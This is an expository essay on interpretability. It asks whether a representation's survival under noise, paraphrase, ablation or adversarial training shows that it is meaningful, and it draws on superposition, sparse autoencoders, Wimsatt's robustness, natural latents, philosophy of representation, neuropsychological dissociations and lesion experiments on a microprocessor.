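# Whether robustness to perturbation identifies meaningful internal representations in neural networks

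## What does it mean for a representation to survive a perturbation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples, so nobody designs the function's intermediate steps or knows in advance what they compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the trained network's internals. Much of their work involves perturbing the network or its input, for example by adding noise, rewording the input or removing part of the network, and checking what stays the same. Some researchers then treat whatever stays the same as the part worth interpreting, because they expect perturbations to disrupt accidents of training but not meaningful structure. How good that reasoning is depends on what they perturbed and what stayed the same.

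### Activations, features and the residual stream

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, write a network as a chain of layers,

$$z_t = h_t(z_{t-1}, \dots, z_0; \theta_t), \qquad z_0 = x,$$

where $x$ is the input (the pixel values of a photograph, for example) and $\theta_t$ stands for the weights of layer $t$. The list of numbers $z_t$ is the layer's activation. A single coordinate of it is a unit, or neuron; in image networks "unit" can also mean a channel, the responses of one filter across the whole picture. A layer usually applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinearity such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. A representation is a pattern of activation that somebody takes to carry information about something. Whether a given pattern deserves the name is part of what is at issue.

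Many single units are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore works with features, which are properties that a network computes from its input, and supposes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A layer with $n$ coordinates can have only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

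The view that features are separate directions is a working assumption. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that features sometimes share dimensions because the data have their own geometry. For example, activations form helices in models that do modular arithmetic. Describing features as a list of independent directions loses this geometry.

Most current language models are transformers. They process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues set out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), layer $l$ changes this vector by addition:

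$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^l$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the sum rather than overwriting it, so removing one layer's contribution leaves the earlier contributions in place for later layers to use.

To read features out of superposed activations, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation $z$ into a much longer list $f(z)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

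$$f(z) = \sigma(W_{enc}\, z + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = W_{dec}\, f(z) + b_{dec}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Training minimises $\lVert z - \hat z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(z)\rVert_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in $f(z)$, so most of them end up at zero. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$. For the language model Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active at a time. They penalised the number of active entries instead of their total size. An SAE is a separate network and its reconstruction is approximate, so a change in its active features may reflect a change in the model's own computation or only in how the SAE represents it.

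### Ways of disturbing a network

The simplest perturbation is random noise on the input. A researcher adds a random vector to an image $x$ and counts how often the network's answer changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that most image classifiers tolerate a great deal of this noise. An adversarial perturbation is instead found by search. It is either the smallest change $r$ for which the answer on $x + r$ differs from the answer on $x$, or the change within a fixed size limit that most increases the network's error. The same classifiers that tolerate heavy noise fail on such changes for virtually any image, even when the change is too small to see. This happens because the boundary between one answer and another lies far from the image in most directions but very close in a few. Random noise almost never points in one of those few directions, so tolerance of noise is poor evidence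 about the worst case.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so researchers perturb it by rewording it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use three strengths of paraphrase: swapping one content word for a synonym, swapping all the content words before the target word, and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Even the single-word swaps changed the next-token prediction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 21% of the time. In those cases, a change in the representation is not obviously a fault in the representation.

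Other disturbances go directly to the inside of the network. Activation noise adds a random vector to the activation at a chosen layer. Ablation overwrites the output of one part, and the methods differ in what they write there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out the definitions:

- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the part's average output, which that paper computes over 20,000 samples and separately for each position in the text.
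- Resample ablation writes the output that the part had on another, independently drawn input.

None of these values is neutral. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a resting state for a part of a network, although it is one for an SAE feature. The mean can be just as unnatural. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example in which the joint activity of two units always lies on a circle, and their mean is the centre, a value they never take. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that the main argument for resampling is that zeros and means push the network too far from activations it could really have. If behaviour collapses after a zero ablation, the cause may be the strange value rather than the missing information.

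Resampling needs a second input, and the choice of that input determines what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian translation of the original sentence locates the parts that deal with the language. A part that registers only that the text is English would have the same activations after the Louvre swap, however much the model relied on it, because both sentences are English.

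### Training against the worst case

Researchers can also build resistance in. Adversarial training fits a network to the worst small input changes that a search can find, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{r_i \in \mathcal S} \; L(\theta,\, x_i + r_i,\, y_i).$$

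The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is on training input $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes $r_i$. The original formula averages over the data distribution, from which the training examples are a sample. The inner maximisation attacks the network by starting near $x_i$ and repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that increases the loss. If a step takes the change $r_i$ outside $\mathcal S$, the attack moves it back inside. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) under their strongest attacks.

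Researchers choose the set $\mathcal S$. Mądry and colleagues limited how much any single pixel could change, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that training against one type of change need not protect against another. The objective contains only the loss at the output and no term for internal activations, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether an adversarially trained network has more stable internal representations, let alone more meaningful ones.

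### Stability, dispensability and recovery

In these experiments the word "survive" does not always have the same subject.

| | What the researcher disturbs | What the researcher measures | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The input, in ways that should not matter | The representation | The representation |
| Dispensability | A part of the network, by removing it | The network's behaviour | The behaviour, without the part |
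| Recovery | An activation early in the network | Later activations, and the output | The later state of the network |

A representation that never changes is perfectly stable but carries no information. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE whose built-in constants are so large that the same features are active on every input. Its features overlap perfectly before and after any paraphrase, but a researcher would learn nothing about the model from them. Stability is therefore only interesting in a representation that does change when something relevant changes. The researcher also decides which changes "should not matter", and the network may not have been trained to ignore them.

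A test of dispensability removes part of the network and checks whether the behaviour survives. McGrath and colleagues describe a natural expectation that removing a part that matters for some input should worsen performance on that input, and they think this is a reasonable definition of importance. By that definition, unchanged behaviour is evidence that the part is unimportant. Robustness can therefore lead researchers to opposite conclusions. One may call a feature meaningful because it stays stable under noise, while another may call a unit unimportant because the network's behaviour is robust to its removal.

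A network's output can stay the same after a perturbation either because the network recovered or because it did not need the perturbed representation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which researchers added noise to the vectors that encode the words of a prompt. At a noise level only slightly below the one in the original experiment, the model could still arrive at the right completion. The output does not show whether later layers cancelled the noise, were insensitive to it, or drew on another copy of the information. In some language models, later parts increase their contribution when an earlier one is missing, an effect known as self-repair. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to compare the later activations with those of an undisturbed run. Even if the comparison showed that later layers cancelled the noise, it would not show that the activation they repaired was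 meaningful.

### Three units and a threshold

Ablating a single unit cannot distinguish a duplicated signal from an unused one, but ablating units jointly can. In a toy network, units A, B and C each output 1 on some input. The network answers "yes" if A + B is greater than 0.5, and C is connected to nothing. Setting any one unit to zero leaves the answer at "yes", because A + B is still at least 1. Single ablations therefore show no effect for any of the three units, although A and B both carry the signal that decides the answer and C has no influence on it. Setting both A and B to zero flips the answer, whereas removing C along with either of them does not.

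This is a numerical version of the OR gate in Heimersheim and Nanda, where either of two inputs is enough. Philosophers call the problem overdetermination. In an example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either throw alone would have broken it. By a simple counterfactual test, neither of them broke the bottle, because it would still have broken without that person's throw. Besides removing A and B together, we can avoid the problem by starting from an input on which both are 0 and the answer is "no", then restoring one unit at a time. Restoring A alone produces "yes", while restoring C does nothing. Removal tests whether a part is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, and neither implies the other. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either A or B would flip the answer, but restoring just one of them would not.

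Even when A and B are removed together, the result depends on the type of ablation. Suppose A and B always agree and are on for half of all inputs. Mean ablation then sets each to 0.5, so their sum is 1 and the answer stays "yes". The test fails this way whenever the signal is on for more than a quarter of inputs. Resampling both units from the same other input works better because half the draws set both to 0, which flips the answer.

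The other difficulty is the number of combinations to test. A thousand units make 499,500 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough, because a signal could have three copies or ten. Mueller regards a search through all combinations as intractable. He also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each one's contribution can be measured.

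In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for duplicated signals in the smallest version of GPT-2. One of their tasks was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink. They searched for important connections once by removal and once by restoration, and classed those that only restoration found as OR connections. Removing one of these had little effect on the output, and the connections entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from parts with the same function, as would be expected if the signals were duplicated. The first result is not fully independent evidence, though, because a connection whose removal had a large effect would not have been classed as OR. The number of OR connections also depended heavily on the search method.

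### What "meaningful" might claim

When people infer that a representation is meaningful because it survives perturbation, they may be drawing any of three conclusions. The first is that the representation is easier for people to understand. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described studies that suggested this about adversarially trained image networks, but in 2020 they still treated it as a hypothesis that needed confirmation. The second is that the network's behaviour depends on the representation. The third is that the representation tracks structure in the world rather than a quirk of one network or one set of training data.

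Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as properties that people can understand, because AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might well compute some important chemical property that nobody has yet recognised. The network would be using a real chemical property, but a person inspecting the activations could not interpret it.

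## Why might survival be a sign of meaning?

The arguments for treating survival under perturbation as a sign of meaning come mostly from the philosophy of science and probability theory. They depend on conditions that many perturbation experiments do not meet.

### Agreement between independent methods

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) calls a thing robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it give the same result. He treats robustness as a criterion of reality. For example, we find the edges of a table in roughly the same place by sight and by touch, and hardly any illusion could affect all our senses so consistently.

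The argument depends on how errors combine. If each of $m$ independent lines of support for a result fails with probability $p_0$, they all fail with probability $p_0^m$. For example, three independent lines that each fail one time in ten will all fail only one time in a thousand.

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and Wimsatt describes a case in which they were not. Biologists had built mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a whole group of organisms. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm selection between individuals. He re-examined twelve of the models and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which strongly biased the results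 against group selection. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all five. The models agreed largely because they shared mistakes, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than twelve independent results would have been.

Survival of a single kind of disturbance is weaker evidence than agreement between methods. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations, and finds that its answer stays the same under 1,000 random draws of noise. The researcher has used one method 1,000 times, and if the probe tracks the wrong property, it does so in every run. Several unrelated disturbances would make a better test, and agreement between a probe, an ablation experiment and a separately trained network would be better still. Shared assumptions could still undermine the result.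 For instance, a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder are both designed to find directions in activation space, so their agreement is poor evidence that the feature is a direction.

Wimsatt also has an argument that applies more directly to disturbances. A large-scale description groups many small-scale states together, as when many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature. Most small changes to the molecules therefore make no difference at the larger scale, and changing the large-scale behaviour usually requires changing a large-scale variable. By analogy, a pattern that survives noise in individual units might be the right level at which to explain a network. But grouping states together discards information, and a description that discards all of it survives any disturbance, so the argument needs some condition on how much information the description must keep.

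### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give such a condition in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. They are motivated partly by wanting to translate between the concepts of people and those of AI systems.

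The answer involves two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$. The mediation condition is

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\, P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

Once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that connects them. The redundancy condition is

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon,$$

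where $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $\Lambda$ after we have seen one part. In the exact case $\epsilon$ is zero, and either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Redundancy is the condition that corresponds to survival, since we could lose $X_1$ completely and still recover $\Lambda$ from $X_2$.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

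Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, all the information $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must pass through the mediator. A redundant latent can be recovered from either one, so it is part of what they share, and the mediator must contain it. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, then Bob's determines hers.

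They also show that, given mediation, Alice can have this guarantee only if her latent is redundant. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

This makes the survival argument precise. A variable that survives the loss of either part of the data will be present in every latent that fully explains how the parts are related. But the theorem assumes that Bob has such a latent, and a trained network may contain no variable that mediates between the relevant observables. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear in systems with limited bandwidth and in systems that must cope with the loss of individual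 inputs, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof. The theorem also covers only the loss of part of the data, not noise in a layer or the removal of a unit.

### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 620 heads, so the estimated chance of heads is 0.62. Deleting one head from the record changes the estimate to 619/999, or 0.6196, and deleting one tail changes it to 620/999, or 0.6206. Both changes are tiny compared with the estimate's statistical uncertainty of about 0.015. But the outcome of flip 417 does not survive deleting that flip from the record. From the other 999 flips, we can infer only that it was heads with probability of about 0.62, which leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a fair coin.

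The redundancy condition is harder to meet than surviving the loss of any one flip. If we treat the flips as 1,000 separate observables, redundancy requires that we be able to estimate the bias from each flip alone, and one flip gives very little information about it. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell get a better approximation by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. If we split the coin flips the same way, we can estimate the bias from either half to within about 0.02. The halves are also independent once we know the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over them.

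They also calculate a related case exactly. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

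We can still tell which side won after losing a whole batch, but the winning side is not a natural latent. It fails mediation because it omits most of the information that connects the batches. Even if we know that heads won, we expect about 900 heads in the second batch when the first had 900, but about 550 when the first had 550. A complete record of the first batch would mediate perfectly, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

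### What makes a state a representation?

A variable can carry information without representing anything. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does. One natural response is that the thermometer has the function of representing temperature and an ordinary rock does not. On this usage, a representation can be false, unlike information.

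In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Shea (2018) bases his account of representation on functions of this kind and defines them partly by robustness. An output $F$ is a robust outcome function of a system if the system produces $F$ in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, so that producing it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection, learning from feedback and the survival of the organism can all stabilise an outcome, and deliberate design can also supply the function. Shea calls such an outcome a task function. Internal states count as representations when they have an exploitable relation to the environment, such as a correlation, and the system performs its task by processing them.

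In this account the outcome is robust, but the internal state may have to change to produce it. In one of Shea's examples, a person reaches for a target that experimenters secretly move while the person's eyes are moving. The arm adjusts in mid-reach and the finger still lands on the target. Similarly, people who put on goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees miss at first, but learn to compensate over a series of attempts. In both cases, people succeed because the internal states guiding the arm change. If the internal estimate of the target's position stayed the same when the target moved, the finger would miss. A researcher who looked only for activations that never changed would therefore overlook the representation that explains the success.

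Robust outcomes can occur without representations. Shea notes that biological development can reach the same result through parallel and backup mechanisms that represent nothing. He also imagines a ball that shakes itself indiscriminately and so reaches the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points. The ball does the same thing in all circumstances, so there is no reason to explain its success by representation. Self-repair in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the part it compensates for was a representation.

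In a reply to reviewers, Shea reports Robert Rupert's objection that his account relies on too narrow a view of what the cognitive sciences explain. If those sciences also explain things other than success at stabilised tasks, a state might be a representation without contributing to any robust outcome.

Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed criteria specifically for language models. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), she asks when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as grammatical number, and sets three conditions:

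- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

None of these conditions mentions stability, and a pattern could meet all three and still fall apart under slight noise.

Probes test the information condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, where a probe predicts the state of a square from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test use, a researcher can alter the activations to correspond to a different property and check whether the behaviour changes to match. In this test, the evidence for a representation is that the original behaviour does not survive. *Standards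 for Belief Representations in LLMs* applies similar reasoning to beliefs. If a model's answers get worse as a supposed belief becomes less accurate, that is evidence that the model uses that belief.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the general case for such experiments by comparing them with interventions in neuroscience, which aim to find the mechanisms behind a capacity instead of only recording which inputs go with which outputs. In a language model, the capacity might be translation or answering arithmetic questions. They acknowledge major differences between evolved nervous systems and engineered networks, but they think the motive for intervening is similar. Interventions can still mislead, for example when they create activations the network would never produce on its own.

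Philosophers also disagree about Harding's criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that they make representation relative to a task, so the same activations might represent a property in one task but not in another. It argues that this makes claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. But if Harding is right that representation is relative to a task, an ablation that leaves performance on one task intact shows only that the ablated part is not needed for that task.

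### A signal that always survives and a signal with one copy

A smoke detector that always sounds is as stable, and as useless, as the imagined SAE whose features are active on every input. In terms of information theory, the information that a signal $S$ carries about a condition $Z$ is

$$I(S; Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z).$$

If $S$ never varies, both terms on the right are zero, so the detector carries no information about smoke and fails Harding's information condition.

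Wimsatt saw the same danger in psychological testing. He interprets Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's requirement of discriminant validity as a guard against tests that agree only because they are insensitive to what they are supposed to measure. The mediation condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is a similar safeguard. A constant latent satisfies redundancy because its value is never uncertain. But it fails mediation whenever $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated, because it doesn't explain the correlation.

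A variable can also be meaningful without surviving perturbation. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle, whose colour can be worked out from any one of several small patches. A serial number on the frame might appear in only one patch, so covering that patch would hide it, even though it identifies the bicycle far better than the colour does. A natural latent over the patches excludes the serial number by definition. The theorem identifies which variables an agent can be sure of translating, but it does not imply that all others are meaningless.

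Extra copies can make a signal more durable without changing its content. Suppose an owner engraves a bicycle's serial number in three places, and each engraving wears away with probability 0.1, independently of the others. By Wimsatt's formula, the chance of losing the number falls from 0.1 to 0.001, but the number still identifies the same bicycle. A network might likewise keep several copies of a trivial signal and only one of an important signal.

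A defender of the inference can reply that survival is only supposed to be evidence, and evidence can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Let $M$ mean that a representation is meaningful and $S$ that it survives a particular test. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}.$$

If 80% of meaningful patterns survive the test and only 20% of accidental ones do, survival multiplies the odds that a pattern is meaningful by four. If many of the accidental patterns are insensitive to everything, so that 60% of them survive, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Screening out the insensitive patterns beforehand would make survival stronger evidence. This reply is sound but incomplete, because neither Wimsatt's argument nor the theorem about natural latents establishes the percentages for trained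 networks.

### Who decides which changes should not matter?

Stability always depends on a set of changes. If $T$ is a set of changes to the input, a representation $r$ is stable over $T$ when

$$r(t(x)) \approx r(x)$$

for every change $t$ in $T$ and every input $x$. If the only member of $T$ is the change that does nothing, every representation is stable. If $T$ contains every change that turns one possible input into another, only representations that are practically constant are stable. Between those extremes, the answer depends on what we put in $T$. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. The number of dark pixels stays the same, but a good representation of the digit should change.

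Wimsatt describes a case in which an unsuitable procedure removed a real object from the data. To improve spacecraft pictures of Mars, scientists combined several images so that random noise averaged out and anything that stayed in place became clearer. Deimos, one of the planet's two moons, was in a different place in each image, so the procedure removed it along with the noise. Because the scientists knew Deimos was there, they could adjust the program to find it. Researchers who study a network's activations often lack such independent knowledge, and may never notice if a perturbation test discards something real.

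The set of perturbations that researchers choose for an experiment on a network can reflect human abilities more than anything about the network. People regard tiny changes to an image as irrelevant partly because they cannot see them, and researchers dispute whether the features that such changes flip are real structure or artefacts. Natural latents also involve a choice, since Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

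Shea's account can make the choice less arbitrary because the system's task determines which external conditions are relevant. A condition is relevant if it affects whether the system can achieve the outcome or whether the outcome is likely to be successful. The alignment of the planets usually affects neither. Inputs count as different only if the system is sensitive to the difference, and even that is not always enough. If a mechanism that detects a temperature of 20°C also responds at 19.5°C and to an increase in light, Shea treats the two temperatures as the same type of input and the light as a different one.

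For a language model, though, the differences that matter for the training task may not be the ones that matter to the researcher. Different words tend to have different continuations, so treating synonyms differently can help a model predict the next token. It is therefore not surprising that a single synonym can change GPT-2's prediction, as Ladner and Althoff found. A representation that changes with the wording may be useful for prediction even though it fails a test of stability under paraphrase. That test is still appropriate for finding out whether the model represents meaning separately from wording, but failing it does not show that the representation is an accident of training.

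Besides judging whether a result is robust, Wimsatt's procedure includes finding the range of conditions over which it holds and explaining why it fails elsewhere. Deimos's orbit around Mars, for example, explains why the moon vanished from the combined pictures. For a network, this means varying the set of changes and investigating the ones that break a representation, since they may reveal what it depends on.

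## What can damage to one part reveal about its function?

Neurologists were inferring what parts of the brain do from what patients could no longer do after damage to them long before anyone ablated a unit in a neural network. In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from rats and tested how well they remembered a maze. Their memory loss depended mostly on how much cortex he removed and very little on where he removed it. No single region was indispensable, but that did not mean the cortex played no part in the memory. Lashley concluded that the memory was spread across the cortex, but his results could also be explained by rats using sight, smell and touch together to find their way, with larger lesions depriving them of more of these senses.

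### Single and double dissociations

Other lesions are more selective. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation, which is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on separate machinery. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but runs badly. Walking and running both depend on the knee, but running demands more of it.

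A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known pair. Patient KT could read all regular words and invented non-words but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint", whose spelling is a poor guide to their sound. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. Many researchers concluded that readers have one module that stores whole words and another that applies spelling rules. According to McClelland and Lupyan's *Commentary on Thomas*, others used the same reasoning to argue for separate brain mechanisms for regular and irregular past tenses.

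Damage to a single system can produce some double dissociations. Suppose two tasks draw on a shared resource, and a patient has an amount $r$ of it left. The patient's performance on the tasks is $f_1(r)$ and $f_2(r)$, and neither gets worse as $r$ increases. Patient A has more left and scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2. Patient B has less left and scores 20% and 50%. Patient A does better on task 1 and patient B does better on task 2 only because the two tasks respond differently to loss of the same resource. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

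We can rule out the shared-resource model if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks. In that model, $r_A > r_B$ implies both $f_1(r_A) \ge f_1(r_B)$ and $f_2(r_A) \ge f_2(r_B)$, so the patient with more of the resource can't be worse at either task. Some real pairs of patients show this pattern. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can't explain both patients' scores, but one system that can be damaged in more than one way still could.

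### Plaut's damaged reader

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings and had no separate components for abstract and concrete words. According to Bullinaria, the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten units in between, and it learned 40 words. It also had "clean-up" units, which exchanged signals with the meaning units until a rough pattern settled into the meaning of a known word. Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average and abstract words had 4.7, because the designers assumed that concrete words have richer meanings.

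Damage in different places produced opposite deficits. In earlier tests of the same network, after 20% of the connections from the letter units to the next layer were removed, it could read 53% of concrete words but only 25% of abstract ones. After 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units were removed, it could read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but Bullinaria argues that abstract words, which have few features, depended more on the direct route from the letters, while concrete words made more use of the clean-up units.

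As Malharin and colleagues describe Plaut's results, damage near the letters mostly harmed abstract words and damage near the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words, but random damage in either place could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have lesions in the same place. Plaut concluded that this raises specific concerns about single-patient studies.

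Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over Plaut's first result is mainly about the word "module", which he would rather modellers stopped using. The two sites contribute to different degrees to abstract and concrete words, so he finds it unsurprising that damaging them has different effects. That seems right about the network, but it also means that the traditional inference from lesion studies fails here. The inference would be that one part handles abstract words and another handles concrete words, but Plaut's network had neither part.

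Bullinaria has a more serious objection to double dissociations in small networks generally. A unit's input is a sum of contributions, $\sum_j w_{ij} a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the previous layer and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $i$. In a small network, one contribution can be much larger than the sum because others cancel it, so removing a single connection can change the output drastically. Bullinaria trained networks on a mixture of regular and irregular items. With 30 hidden units (units between input and output), many contributions were larger than their sums, but with 100, very few were. He and Chater had found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as they made networks larger, leaving a single dissociation in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. Plaut's layers of ten units look vulnerable to the same problem,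 at least where random lesions in one place had opposite effects. The average difference between the two places is harder to explain this way.

Malharin and colleagues tried to repeat the result in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten networks on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections either between letters and meanings or among the meaning units. After the first kind of damage, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. The second kind harmed concrete words more in nearly every case. They count the first result as a double dissociation, but their criterion is very weak. It requires only that some networks have a larger error on abstract words and others on concrete words, which random variation would produce whenever the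 average difference was small. The second result is probably more informative because it shows specialisation developing in a network that nobody had divided into modules.

Dissociations can still test existing theories and rule some out, even if no general rule lets us identify modules from them. Chater points out that even a single dissociation is a powerful constraint when whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. WB's inability to read non-words is an example, because some neural network models of reading have trouble reproducing it.

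### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody can check what brain lesions suggest against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose design is completely known. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I, and of the nearly identical chip in the Atari Video Game System. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours, and removed transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still start.

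Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Jonas and Kording know that none of the transistors is specific to Donkey Kong, because they make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A researcher who treated these results like lesions in a brain might still conclude that one was. Suppose that Donkey Kong adds two large numbers while starting and the other games don't. A transistor that carries a digit in that addition would then appear to be specialised for Donkey Kong, though a fourth game might need it as well.

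The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect are just as easy to misread. Some could be redundant, but others could perform functions that other programs need but none of the three games used while starting. Nobody played the games in the experiment, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for player input.

Recording the transistors' activity also failed to reveal their function. The researchers found a few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five they show is directly related to the brightness of the next pixel. A unit's activity can therefore correlate with a property that the unit does not compute, just as a unit can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it.

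Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been limited to a single operation, such as doing the same sum at every step. Larger lesions can also be easier to interpret. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with a faulty display share damage to the video card. She has located a part that the display depends on, but she still doesn't know how a video card works. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they do not count knowing where a function is as understanding it.

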